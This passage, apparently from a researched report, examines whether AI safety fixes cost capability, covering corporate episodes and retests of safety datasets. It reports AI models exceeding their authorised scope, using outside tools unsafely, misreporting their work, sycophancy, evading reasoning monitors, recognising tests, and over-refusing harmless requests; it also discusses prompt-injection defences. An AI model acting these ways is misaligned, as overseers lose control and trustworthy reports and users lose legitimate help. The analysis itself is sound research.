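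In another part of the study, the researchers' choice of measure is open to dispute. They gave the models exercises in challenging unhelpful thoughts and, in 29 of the exercises, added a line in which the client mentioned distress such as thoughts of self-harm. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 usually completed the exercise but often added a question about the client's safety, and its score for avoiding unnecessary interruptions fell from 0.99 to 0.61. Two other models carried on without asking about safety, which Suhas and colleagues describe as robust. But many people would want a therapist to ask about thoughts of self-harm, and a test of crisis response could reverse the ranking.

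The study also can't show how much of this was due to safety training. It doesn't compare the models with versions that lacked the training, and the weaker models may simply have misunderstood the scene. Its most alarming results, for patients at imminent risk, come from only six scenarios, and the paper gives two different appropriateness scores for Sonnet 4.6 on them, 0.72 and 0.33.

### A rate relative to its measures

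The best reply to the measurement view is that many useful statistics depend on a definition. The unemployment rate depends on whether it counts people who have given up looking for work, but governments can choose a definition, publish the result and track it over time. Researchers can do the same with joint gains if they choose their tests and margins before seeing the results. They could then report, for example, that 30% of a stated set of fixes reduced deception on one named test and raised programming scores by more than a point on another.

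Reporting the rate under several measures shows how much the choice of measure matters. If the rate stays between 25% and 35% on every reasonable pair of tests, the choice makes little practical difference, but if it ranges from 10% to 70%, a single figure would mislead and the range is the main result. Changing the margin alone can have a large effect on the rate, as it did for the ten attempts from *Beyond SFT*.

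Researchers also have to decide in advance how to combine the test results. Suppose a fix has no real effect on capability, and each of three tests is equally likely to show a small rise or a small fall, independently of the others. The chance that at least one score rises is 87.5%, and the chance that all three do is 12.5%. A developer who reports all three tests but decides what counts as a gain after seeing the scores can therefore make most such fixes appear to improve capability.

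Choosing a measure early doesn't make it a good one. A team that commits to F1 on R-Judge before starting work could still reward a model that calls everything unsafe. It would help to check beforehand how each safety test scores a model that always refuses, one that always raises the alarm and one that can't act at all. If any of these scores well, the test needs to be paired with a second one that measures useful work on harmless requests.

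Because the rate depends on how safety and capability are measured, rates from different studies are hard to combine. A rate of 40% in one study and 20% in another could mean that the first team had better fixes, or only that it counted unanswered questions differently. To find out, someone would have to score both sets of fixes on the same tests.

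## What companies have done with safety measures that carried a cost

Better tests would make a joint-gain rate easier to interpret, but they wouldn't show how strongly companies filter what they adopt and publish. The published cases are a poor guide to the rest if companies nearly always drop safety measures that have drawbacks for them, and a better guide if companies often accept the drawbacks and describe them openly. Companies don't publish lists of what they dropped, so most of the evidence comes from a few episodes in which outsiders learned what happened. In each episode, it matters whether the measure reduced capability, use or revenue, because a company may tolerate one of these losses and not another.

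### The watermark OpenAI didn't release

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a reliable way to detect text written by ChatGPT and had not released it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing among candidates according to their probabilities. OpenAI's method uses a watermark, which nudges those choices into a pattern that readers won't notice but a detector can look for. A longer text gives the detector more choices to check. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Leadership Split Over In-House AI Watermarking Technology* cites internal documents as saying the method was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text.

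Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes the Journal's article alongside OpenAI's reply. According to the article, OpenAI staff had debated watermarking ChatGPT's output for roughly two years, and the tool had been ready for about a year. In an internal test, the watermark did not harm ChatGPT's output, so the expected drawback was that people would use ChatGPT less. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) highlighted the article's survey figures. In April 2023, nearly 30% of the ChatGPT users OpenAI surveyed said they would use it less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't, and 69% expected such technology to lead to false accusations. In another survey that month, people around the world favoured an AI detection tool by four to one.

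The 30% figure is the share of surveyed users who said they would cut their use, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI expected to lose 30% of its business. If all users were equally active and that group cut its use by a tenth, total use would fall by 3%. People also don't always do what they say in surveys, and the question assumed a rival without watermarks.

On the day the article appeared, OpenAI added a note about the watermark to an older post. It wrote that the watermark survived small changes such as paraphrasing, but that people could easily defeat it by translating the text or having another model reword it. It also worried about stigmatising people who use AI to write in a second language, but didn't mention the survey.

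Both are good reasons, so the episode doesn't prove that OpenAI withheld the watermark to keep its users. Willison points out that competition makes a watermark less effective as well as more costly, because someone determined to cheat can switch to a model without one. But outsiders learned about the commercial reason only because someone showed the Journal internal documents.

Google, by contrast, put SynthID-Text, a watermark that works in a similar way, into its Gemini chatbot. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (*Nature*, 2024), Google DeepMind researchers described a test on nearly 20 million Gemini responses. The rates at which users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down differed by no more than a few hundredths of a percentage point between watermarked and ordinary responses.

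Language Log expected the tricks that defeat OpenAI's watermark to work on Google's too. If so, vulnerability to tampering can't fully explain why only Google released its watermark. Google may have had less to lose if students who wanted to avoid detection left, or it may have judged an imperfect watermark more useful than OpenAI did. Google's test also couldn't measure the loss of users that worried OpenAI, because a user who rates an answer highly may still leave for a chatbot whose text teachers can't detect.

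Comparing Google's watermark with OpenAI's supports the selection view in one respect, since Google both deployed its watermark and published the test results. But neither watermark seems to have reduced answer quality. Both would count as fixes that left capability unchanged on the usual tests, so releasing OpenAI's watermark would not have added a public example of a safety fix that reduced capability.

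### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's process for deciding which changes to adopt had let through one that made the model less safe.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained its decision to launch the update. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Before the launch, the new version did well on the company's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a launch specifically measured sycophancy,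 so the company had to weigh good scores against a few people's impressions. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

In November 2025, The New York Times reported that users who received the flattering version had been more likely to come back each day, and that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had objected to that version. The Times also reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that a safer version was not connecting with users, and set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's own account had disclosed the testers' concerns and the users' approval, but not how the update affected daily use.

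If the Times was right, withdrawing the update improved safety but reduced how much people used the product. OpenAI still withdrew it and announced the withdrawal, but only after the flattery had become a public embarrassment and keeping the update had also begun to hurt the company.

The episode also shows how a filter can favour commercial benefits even when nobody deliberately prioritises them. OpenAI could measure within days whether users liked the update, but it had no sycophancy score to compare with that result. Companies can correct this by testing for the harm before they decide. Until they do, they will tend to reject safety fixes with measured drawbacks and unmeasured benefits.

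### A cancelled model is not a rejected fix

By contrast, OpenAI decided in September 2026 to hold off on releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done. The model had improved on "laziness", meaning giving up before a task is finished. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it could continue without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools or services when doing so could be unsafe.

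Jain described this as a trade-off, telling journalists that OpenAI had to find the right line between keeping a model within scope and getting it to persist when it meets obstacles, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. Companies rarely name a safety goal and a capability that conflict in their own products. However, the statement doesn't rule out a fix that improves both. An agent could learn to ask for permission when it needs it and persist the rest of the time. The trade-off also doesn't obviously explain the misleading reports, since a user gains nothing from an inaccurate account of the work.

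The Journal also broke this story, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) repeats the Journal's report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. Jain gave the direction of the changes but no scores, so outsiders can't tell how much laziness fell or how much worse the other behaviour was.

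OpenAI lost use and revenue because customers didn't get a model that did more of their work. How much it lost depends partly on whether it cancelled or postponed the release. Cyprus Mail wrote that OpenAI had scrapped it, while NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called it a delay. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gave the model as an example of one the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so it gave up an earlier launch but kept its place in the market.

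GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't belong on a list of rejected safety fixes, because a new model combines many changes, some made for safety and some for performance. If it contained 30 safety fixes, of which 10 raised capability, 10 lowered it and 10 did neither, cancelling the release would keep all 30 from customers. The ratio of joint gains to trade-offs among the fixes that did reach customers wouldn't change. Some of the 30 might also return in a later model. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI planned to find the cause of the regression and keep refining the underlying model.

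The decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes accept a commercial loss for safety and admit it in public. But the company was under unusual pressure at the time and might not have made the same decision otherwise. NPR reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, and that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

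OpenAI has also voluntarily disclosed drawbacks that users are less likely to notice. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI writes that its new safety requirements slow the release of models, and that it thinks frontier training should take place without live internet access. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra mentions that monitoring the model takes significant computing power. These drawbacks are part of the alignment tax in its broad sense, and they aren't embarrassing to disclose. Heavy spending on monitoring may reassure customers, who may be less pleased to hear that a safety fix made the model worse at programming.

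### The limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic provides the clearest case of a company deliberately reducing capability and disclosing it. The system card for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, described new limits on help with developing frontier language models, such as designing the chips or building the systems used to train them (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Anthropic was worried about how much recent models could speed up their own development. It would make answers to these requests less effective without telling users, although it did tell them when its cybersecurity, biology and chemistry safeguards had intervened.

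This safety fix also had a commercial side, because Anthropic's terms already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. On a test representative of ordinary traffic, failing every affected request would lower the success rate by only about 0.03 percentage points. With a margin of one point, the fix would count as leaving capability unchanged, even though an AI researcher who relied on the model for those requests would have lost far more.

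Anthropic disclosed the limits on Fable 5 in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card but hid them from the people who would receive the weaker answers. Readers found the paragraph, and within hours researchers and policy experts were complaining. Someone who tested Fable 5 without reading the card could easily have concluded that it was simply bad at AI research.

Anthropic soon apologised, saying it had made "the wrong tradeoff", but it kept the limits. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Anthropic now openly passes such requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. The apology was therefore mainly for the secrecy, and users still get less capability on these requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) includes a list of changes, dated two days after the release, which notes that an earlier version described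 the original safeguard.

Fable 5's visible filters also made the model less useful. The Understanding AI article reports that its writer asked the model "What is protein?" and was sent to a weaker one. Before the launch, Anthropic's Dianne Na Penn had told Goldman that the company knew the safeguards would block some harmless requests and was working to improve them. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August the company had cut the number of biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology that could also help someone do harm.

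So a company can adopt a fix that has drawbacks and then weaken or improve it. Someone counting fixes in June would have recorded a very strict biology filter, but by September the filter was much milder. If the new filter catches as many dangerous requests as the old one did, Anthropic found a fix with fewer drawbacks, as we would expect from the argument from engineering search. If it catches fewer, customers' complaints led the company to give up some safety. Outsiders would need to know how many dangerous requests each version let through to tell which happened.

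To see what the 85% reduction could mean, suppose the old filter blocked 1,000 requests and the new one would block only 150 of them, including all the dangerous ones. Then at least 850 of the original blocks stopped harmless requests and were avoidable.

The backlash over the hidden limits could also affect what companies disclose. Anthropic drew criticism because it had published the paragraph, so another company might decide to write less. But researchers might have reacted even more angrily if they had discovered the limits themselves. One episode isn't enough to predict whether companies will disclose less as a result.

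### Announcements and system cards

Readers also learn different things about a model from different documents. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* leads with better results at lower cost. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much to run.

The system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, reports the regressions. GPT-6.2 Astra omitted obstacles from its reports more often and showed more signs of recognising when someone was testing it. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI published these findings even though they were unwelcome for a company that uses such monitoring as a safeguard.

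The card also mentions that after the new models' resistance to jailbreaks fell, OpenAI adjusted the point at which they refuse high-risk requests. The card's summary describes the problem and the fix but doesn't state whether the fix made the models refuse more harmless requests, so an outsider could count this fix but not classify it from the summary.

Someone who collected cases only from launch announcements would therefore see a more flattering selection than someone who read the system cards.

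Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* noted in May 2025 that companies had launched new models without safety reports, and that some reports had appeared months later or never. The article was about a new OpenAI web page with regularly updated scores for harmful content, jailbreaks, factual errors and conflicting instructions. Readers can use these scores to follow a model's safety over time, but not to tell how a particular fix affected capability.

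### Tests before and after a safety measure

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the non-profit research group FAR.AI, examined whether companies had tested their models for dangerous abilities both before and after adding safeguards. The test before shows what someone might do with the model if they got round the safeguards, and the test after shows how well the safeguards work. Disclosing both results comes closer to providing the information needed to count fixes.

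They looked at seven AI systems from 2024 and early 2025, and found detailed results of both kinds only for OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had not yet published a similar report on o3, the model behind its Deep Research tool. The other companies' reports had different gaps:

| Company and model | What Bowen and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 3.5 | tests on a version that refused less, but none with safeguards in place |
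| Google, Gemini 1.5 | tests with safeguards in place only |
| Alibaba, Qwen-2.5 | basic tests with safeguards in place only |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | a vague statement that it had detected no meaningful help to malicious users |
| DeepSeek, R1 | no reported safety tests |

The accompanying paper, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), adds that companies used different methods and often reported results too vaguely to help policymakers.

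Bowen and colleagues also showed that testing only a model's knowledge can miss differences in risk. They tested four models on potentially dangerous chemistry, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone trying to build a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70% to 75% of the knowledge questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with 50% of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%.

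The missing results might not have shown whether there was an alignment tax. A company could report dangerous abilities before and after a safety measure without testing whether the model had become worse at ordinary programming or writing. The safeguard is meant to lower the model's score for helping to make a chemical weapon, so that drop shouldn't count as a loss of capability here. Even o1's fuller report would therefore not be enough to classify each of its safeguards as a joint gain or a trade-off fix.

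A preference for publishing good news also doesn't explain all the gaps. Anthropic reported what its model could do with fewer refusals but left out the results with safeguards in place, which might have looked better. Cost, haste and the lack of a common standard could explain some of the gaps just as well as selective reporting. The study is also old for this field, and companies' system cards have become much longer since.

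### What companies study and publish

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI written at five leading companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. They classed 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability, then searched titles and abstracts for high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with these subjects.

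A gap of two percentage points is not very striking, but the individual subjects differ more. When a paper had writers from several places, Strauss and colleagues divided it between them. Counted this way, the companies had 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578. These are three of the subjects, with the shares worked out from their counts:

| Subject | Company papers | Share of company total | University papers | Share of university total |
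|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Accuracy, including coding errors | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |

Companies published relatively less than universities on misinformation and medicine, but about twice as much on accuracy. Paying customers notice factual mistakes and broken code, and fixing them improves the product. This fits the idea that companies look hardest for problems whose solutions are likely to improve both safety and capability. However, the counts are small, and a keyword search will miss some papers and wrongly include others.

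If companies do choose problems this way, even an accurate estimate of how often the fixes they try improve both safety and capability would be a poor guide to problems they have less reason to study.

Strauss and colleagues' collection also included only four papers on moderation and filtering. Filters such as Fable 5's are among the safety measures most likely to annoy users by blocking harmless requests, so these institutions had published little research on an obvious source of trade-offs.

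They counted papers by subject, though, and could not count results that companies withheld. A company with few papers on misinformation might have run few studies or left many unpublished. Their collection also left out system cards, where companies reported several of the drawbacks described above, and it seems to have missed the full InstructGPT paper, which reported worse performance on several tests. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers, compared with 12% at the universities, so companies did not neglect safety as a whole.

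### Research that stays inside companies

Former employees confirm that the companies keep some safety research to themselves. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that many people there worked on safety, but that the company didn't publish most of their work and should do more to publish it. A former OpenAI policy researcher has said that it became much harder to publish policy work that described a problem without offering a solution. If the same preference applied to technical research, successful fixes would be easier to publish than failed ones.

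Much of the missing work may be unpublished for more mundane reasons. Writing a paper takes time, which a small improvement to an internal tool may not justify. Some research would also help people attack the models if published. Researchers at Anthropic have said they are generally free to publish but weigh a paper's value against the effort of writing it. These are a few people's recollections, so they can't show how often any of these reasons applies.

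The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules for publishing research. Papers on generative AI that it considered strategic faced a six-month embargo, and researchers had to convince several members of staff before publishing. Former researchers said DeepMind had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make Gemini look less capable or less safe than its rivals.

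Strauss and colleagues found that published AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep drop at Google DeepMind. They mention competition as a possible reason, but also point to the company's shift from pure research towards building Gemini. A fall in the number of papers doesn't show which kinds of results disappeared.

DeepMind's publication rules could bias the record in either direction. They could hold back a paper showing that a safety fix made Gemini worse, because it might embarrass the company. But competitors would want to copy a fix that made a model both safer and more capable, so a company worried about them might announce that its new model was safer and better while keeping the method secret. Or it might say nothing about the fix, which would hide joint gains as well as trade-offs.

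### Why leaks don't reveal the strength of the filters

It is easier to see the bias in these cases by sorting them according to who made the cost public.

| Measure | Where the cost fell | Did the company adopt it? | Who first made the cost public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text watermark | use, according to a survey | no | the press |
| Withdrawal of the GPT-4o update | use | yes | the press |
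| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | use and revenue | yes | the press |
| Fable 5's limits on AI research help | capability, on a small share of requests | yes, then made them visible | Anthropic |
| Fable 5's biology filters | use | yes, then loosened them | Anthropic |
| Monitoring of GPT-6 Astra | computing cost | yes | OpenAI |

The companies adopted five of the six measures, but this doesn't mean that companies usually accept the drawbacks of safety measures. Customers may notice the effects of an adopted measure, and journalists can ask about it. Rejected measures leave few traces outside the company, so a list like this will include too few of them. The watermark is the only rejected measure here, and the public learned the commercial case against it from leaked documents.

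One leak is also compatible with very different numbers of rejected measures. If each rejected measure had a 50% chance of reaching the press, we would expect one known case from two rejections. If the chance were 1%, we would expect one from 100. Nobody knows the real chance, and it probably varies widely between measures. A tool that catches students cheating with ChatGPT interests many teachers and parents, while few journalists would write about an abandoned change to a training reward that lowered a model's mathematics test score by two points.

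Companies drop or keep quiet about some costly safety measures and openly accept others, but these cases aren't enough to calculate the ratio of reporting chances that the odds formula needs.

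## Whether reported results hold when other researchers test them

Outsiders can check many of the fixes that researchers have published, though they can't recover the ones that companies never mentioned. If a team releases its training data, another team can train a model on it and see whether safety and capability change as reported. A fix that seemed to improve both may turn out to improve one and worsen the other, or the reverse. Some reported gains should also shrink on retesting, because chance made them look larger and so helped get them published.

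A replication repeats an experiment with the same model, data, training and tests. If the result differs, the original result was probably a fluke or a mistake. A transfer test tries the same fix in a different setting, such as on a larger model. If the fix fails there, the original result may still be correct for the original setting.

Most retests of safety fixes are only partial replications, because researchers run an older method as a baseline for a new one and adapt it. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026), for example, used two older data sets as baselines. It trained on one with its own method's settings, and for the other (STAR-1) it added harmless examples and doubled the number of passes through the data. These changes are sensible, but they mean that a different result wouldn't have shown that the original was wrong.

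### What SafeChain's creators reported

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAFECHAIN*, released 40,000 safety examples for training reasoning models. The examples include chains of thought, which older safety data lacked. They had a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answer each request five times, and kept the request only if a safety classifier approved all five answers. They reported that training on these examples made two smaller DeepSeek models safer and preserved, or could improve, their performance on six mathematics and programming benchmarks.

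For comparison, they also trained the models on the same requests with safe answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. These are some of their results, in percent, with averages calculated from all six capability scores:

| Test | 7B: original | 7B: SafeChain | 7B: GPT-3.5 answers | 8B: original | 8B: SafeChain | 8B: GPT-3.5 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 40.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 43.3 | 16.7 |
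| HumanEval (programming) | 39.0 | 63.4 | 62.2 | 45.1 | 54.9 | 51.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.3 | 39.6 | 14.5 | 40.4 | 40.5 | 17.4 |
| Average of all six | 53.6 | 58.2 | 52.3 | 48.5 | 54.3 | 42.3 |
| Safe answers on StrongReject | 36.4 | 53.4 | 95.2 | 46.6 | 62.3 | 98.1 |

SafeChain is a joint gain on both models by these averages, but a few scores account for nearly all of the rise. On the 7B model, HumanEval rose 24.4 points and another programming test rose 10.8, while the average of the other four tests fell 1.9. The GPT-3.5 answers raised HumanEval almost as much, so the increase probably had little to do with SafeChain's own examples.

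On the 8B model, the largest gain was on AIME, which has only 30 questions. The score rose by eight questions, while on the 7B model it fell by two. A change of two could easily be luck. A change of eight is less likely to be, but how much less depends on how many answers changed. Assume each change was equally likely to be for better or worse. If eight answers improved and none got worse, chance would produce a net change that large, in either direction, less than 1% of the time. If 12 improved and four got worse, the figure would be about 8%.

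SafeChain training reduced capability only slightly, but it also improved safety less than training on the GPT-3.5 answers did. Training on the GPT-3.5 answers cut the 7B model's LiveCodeBench score from 39.3% to 14.5% but raised its rate of safe answers on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, to 95.2%. After SafeChain training, the model still gave unsafe answers to nearly half of those requests.

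### A test on other models

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether safety training could leave reasoning intact. They trained the reasoning model s1.1-32B on 1,000 examples from SafeChain. The share of its answers that were harmful fell from 60.4% to 30.8%, but its average accuracy on three reasoning tests also fell, from 63.40% to 56.31%. They concluded that their result contradicted the one from Jiang's team.

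The two experiments differed in almost every respect:

| | Jiang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | two DeepSeek models, 7B and 8B | s1.1, DeepSeek and LIMO models, all 32B |
| Examples | 40,000, of which 22,112 were harmless requests | 1,000, all plainly harmful requests |
| Passes through the data | 2 | 5 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00005 |
| Capability tests | three in mathematics, three in programming | two in mathematics, one in science |
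| Safety tests | StrongReject and WildJailbreak | BeaverTails |

Any of these differences might explain the result. The learning rate was five times as high, and the training data contained only harmful requests, so the model got no practice on ordinary tasks. The choice of model also mattered. After the same safety training, s1.1-32B lost 7.07 points on GPQA, the science test, while DeepSeek-32B lost only 1.01, or about two questions out of 198.

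Huang and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek model lost less because another DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's answers, so the examples resembled its own way of reasoning. That fits the evidence from Xie's and Lee's teams that safety examples written by a different model can damage reasoning.

But DeepSeek-32B's safety also improved less. Its harmful answers fell by 8.6 points, from 50.7% to 42.1%, compared with 29.6 points for s1.1-32B. If the loss on GPQA grew in proportion to the safety gain, DeepSeek-32B would lose 7.07 × 8.6 ÷ 29.6, or about 2.1 points. The smaller safety gain could therefore account for most of the difference in GPQA loss between the two models. The relationship may not be proportional, though, and it wasn't for LIMO-32B, which lost 8.08 points on GPQA and became no safer.

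*Safety Tax* shows that SafeChain's small effect on reasoning doesn't carry over to every model. It doesn't show that the original figures were wrong, since its result on the DeepSeek model, the one most like those first tested, is close to what SafeChain's creators reported. Huang's team also made a data set of short, direct refusals, which cut s1.1-32B's harmful answers to 0.8% but lowered its average reasoning score by 30.91 points. In both papers, the data that made models safest also reduced their reasoning the most.

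### Retests on SafeChain's own models

Two other papers came closer to a replication. *R1-ACT* tested the full 40,000 examples on the same 7B and 8B models. *RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested the 8B model that the SafeChain team had released, so differences in training can't explain its results.

| Test and model | Who tested it | Original | With SafeChain | Change in points |
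|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, 7B | Jiang and colleagues | 39.0 | 63.4 | +24.4 |
| HumanEval, 7B | *R1-ACT* | 77.4 | 64.6 | −12.8 |
| AIME, 8B | Jiang and colleagues | 16.7 | 43.3 | +26.6 |
| AIME, 8B | *R1-ACT* | 23.3 | 16.7 | −6.6 |
| AIME, 8B | Zhang, Zeng and colleagues | 50.6 | 40.5 | −10.1 |

The model trained on SafeChain scored about the same on HumanEval in both tests, at 63.4% and 64.6%, but the original model scored almost twice as high in the retest. The reported 24-point gain therefore seems to come from an unusually low starting score. Jiang's team had applied a repetition penalty on the programming tests because these models tend to repeat themselves. Code naturally repeats words and symbols, so the penalty may have lowered the original model's score more than the trained model's.

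The 8B model's starting score on AIME varied even more, from 16.7% to 50.6%, on the same 30 questions. Jiang's team and the *R1-ACT* team used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token and so gives one fixed answer per question. The *R1-ACT* team also cut off AIME answers at 8,000 tokens, which penalises a model that reasons at length. Zhang's team followed DeepSeek's own procedure, which adds some randomness and averages several answers to each question. Their estimate is probably the most reliable of the three, but even a 10-point loss is only about three questions.

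Another result from *R1-ACT* shows that these scores can depend heavily on the prompt. *R1-ACT* also tested models with an added sentence in every prompt, which asked the model to decide whether the request was harmful before answering. Without the sentence, the original 7B model averaged 72.6% on four reasoning tests and the SafeChain version 62.0%. With it, the original model fell to 68.3% and the SafeChain version rose to 70.3%. The same safety training therefore lowered the average by 10.6 points without the sentence and raised it by 2.0 with it, although the sentence has nothing to do with mathematics or programming. Most of the swing came from AIME, where the SafeChain model went from five correct answers to 14.

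On the other three models in *R1-ACT*, without the added sentence, SafeChain's 40,000 examples lowered average reasoning scores by 1.0 to 1.8 points. Zhang's team found a similar loss on the 8B model, about 1.9 points across five tests. So the claim that SafeChain roughly preserves performance held on most models, but the claim that it can improve performance did not. With a one-point margin, SafeChain's results on two models would count as joint gains in the original paper but as trade-off fixes in the retests.

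Both teams were promoting rival methods, so they had a reason to look for faults. But Zhang's team also reported a result in SafeChain's favour. On harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, the 8B model gave full answers 97.6% of the time after SafeChain training, up from 90.8%. The team's own method, which they describe as not compromising reasoning, lowered the 8B model's rate to 56.8% and the 7B model's from 90.0% to 9.6%.

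### A low-cost claim that held up

STAR-1 did better under retesting. Wang and colleagues had reported that their 1,000 examples made models much safer while lowering reasoning by 1.1% to 3.0%. The *R1-ACT* team used STAR-1 as a baseline on four DeepSeek models, which gives a good test of the claim, since a rival had little to gain from confirming it. Each cell shows the average before and after training, in percent:

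| Model size | Harmful requests answered | Reasoning score | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 74.6 → 22.7 | 36.1 → 40.0 | 98.8 → 34.0 |
| 7B | 79.1 → 22.3 | 72.6 → 71.2 | 99.6 → 66.8 |
| 8B | 79.4 → 17.5 | 58.1 → 56.0 | 99.6 → 78.0 |
| 14B | 75.1 → 18.7 | 74.4 → 74.8 | 98.4 → 88.0 |

All four models became much safer, and their reasoning scores changed by only 0.2 points on average. Two models' scores fell, by 1.4 and 2.1 points, which is within the range Wang's team had reported. The smallest model's gain of 3.9 points might be noise, because AIME makes up a quarter of the reasoning score.

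STAR-1 reduced harmful answers far more than SafeChain did in the same tests, where the 7B model trained on SafeChain still complied with 70% of harmful requests. A strong safety fix can therefore cause little loss of reasoning ability, which the SafeChain case might have left in doubt.

The last column shows less encouraging results for harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process. If refusing them counts as lost capability, STAR-1 is a trade-off fix on all four models.

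That loss may be partly avoidable. STAR-1 comes with an additional set of harmless examples, which *R1-ACT* seems to have left out, since its comparison used only 1,000 examples. In *R1-ACT*'s own method, swapping in just 100 harmless examples raised the share of harmless requests its 8B model answered from 25.2% to 88.0%. The model's reasoning barely changed, though it became slightly less safe.

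Even a confirmed result may not hold for newer models. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applied STAR-1, SafeChain and a third method to two models, one from a newer generation. All three methods helped in part, but the gains were inconsistent across reasoning safety, final-answer safety and helpfulness.

Selection also affects which results get retested. Researchers can check SafeChain and STAR-1 because their data is public. To check the monitor that stopped Qwen-Turbo from cheating, they would need Alibaba's model and training tasks. The commercial fixes this report mainly focuses on are therefore among the hardest to retest.

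### How a win rate can hide a loss

Sometimes a claim that a safety fix didn't reduce capability fails because the original researchers chose a measure that couldn't detect the loss. StruQ and SecAlign train a model to ignore instructions hidden in the material it reads. Their creators reported that the models stayed as useful as before, judging by win rates. A win rate is the share of prompts on which a strong model prefers the tested model's answer to a reference model's. Here the reference was an older OpenAI model, and the models with and without the defences beat it about equally often.

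Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* that a model's win rate can stay the same even if a defence makes the model much worse. Suppose the reference model's answers all deserve 4 out of 10, the original model's deserve 8 and the defended model's deserve 6. Both models beat the weak reference every time, so both have a win rate of 100%, although the defence has lowered answer quality by a quarter.

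They therefore compared the defended models directly with the original, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They also measured absolute performance on tasks with known answers, using 700 prompts from seven ordinary language tasks and 200 general-knowledge questions:

| Model | Language tasks | Knowledge questions | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.65 | 0.45 | |
| With StruQ | 0.54 | 0.35 | 21.6% |
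| With SecAlign | 0.48 | 0.34 | 36.4% |

Both defences lowered both scores, by 10 to 17 points. Their direct win rates were also below the roughly one half expected of a model as good as the original. But the win rates ranked the defences differently from the absolute scores. SecAlign had the better win rate and the worse score on the language tasks, so a developer's choice between the two could depend on the measure.

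The losses were smaller in a second comparison, which used versions built on Llama-3-8B before Meta had trained it to follow instructions. The undefended model in this comparison had ordinary fine-tuning on clean data. StruQ won 48.0% of the time against it and SecAlign won 55.0%, which matches the original claim that the defences did no harm. Absolute scores still fell by 3 to 5 points, though some of this may be noise, since a 3-point fall on the knowledge test is only six questions.

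This second comparison isolates the effect of the defence better, because both models had otherwise similar training. But it can still mislead a developer. The undefended model scored 0.58 on the language tasks, below the 0.65 of Meta's finished model, so a defended model could match the undefended one and still leave the developer worse off than using Meta's model unchanged.

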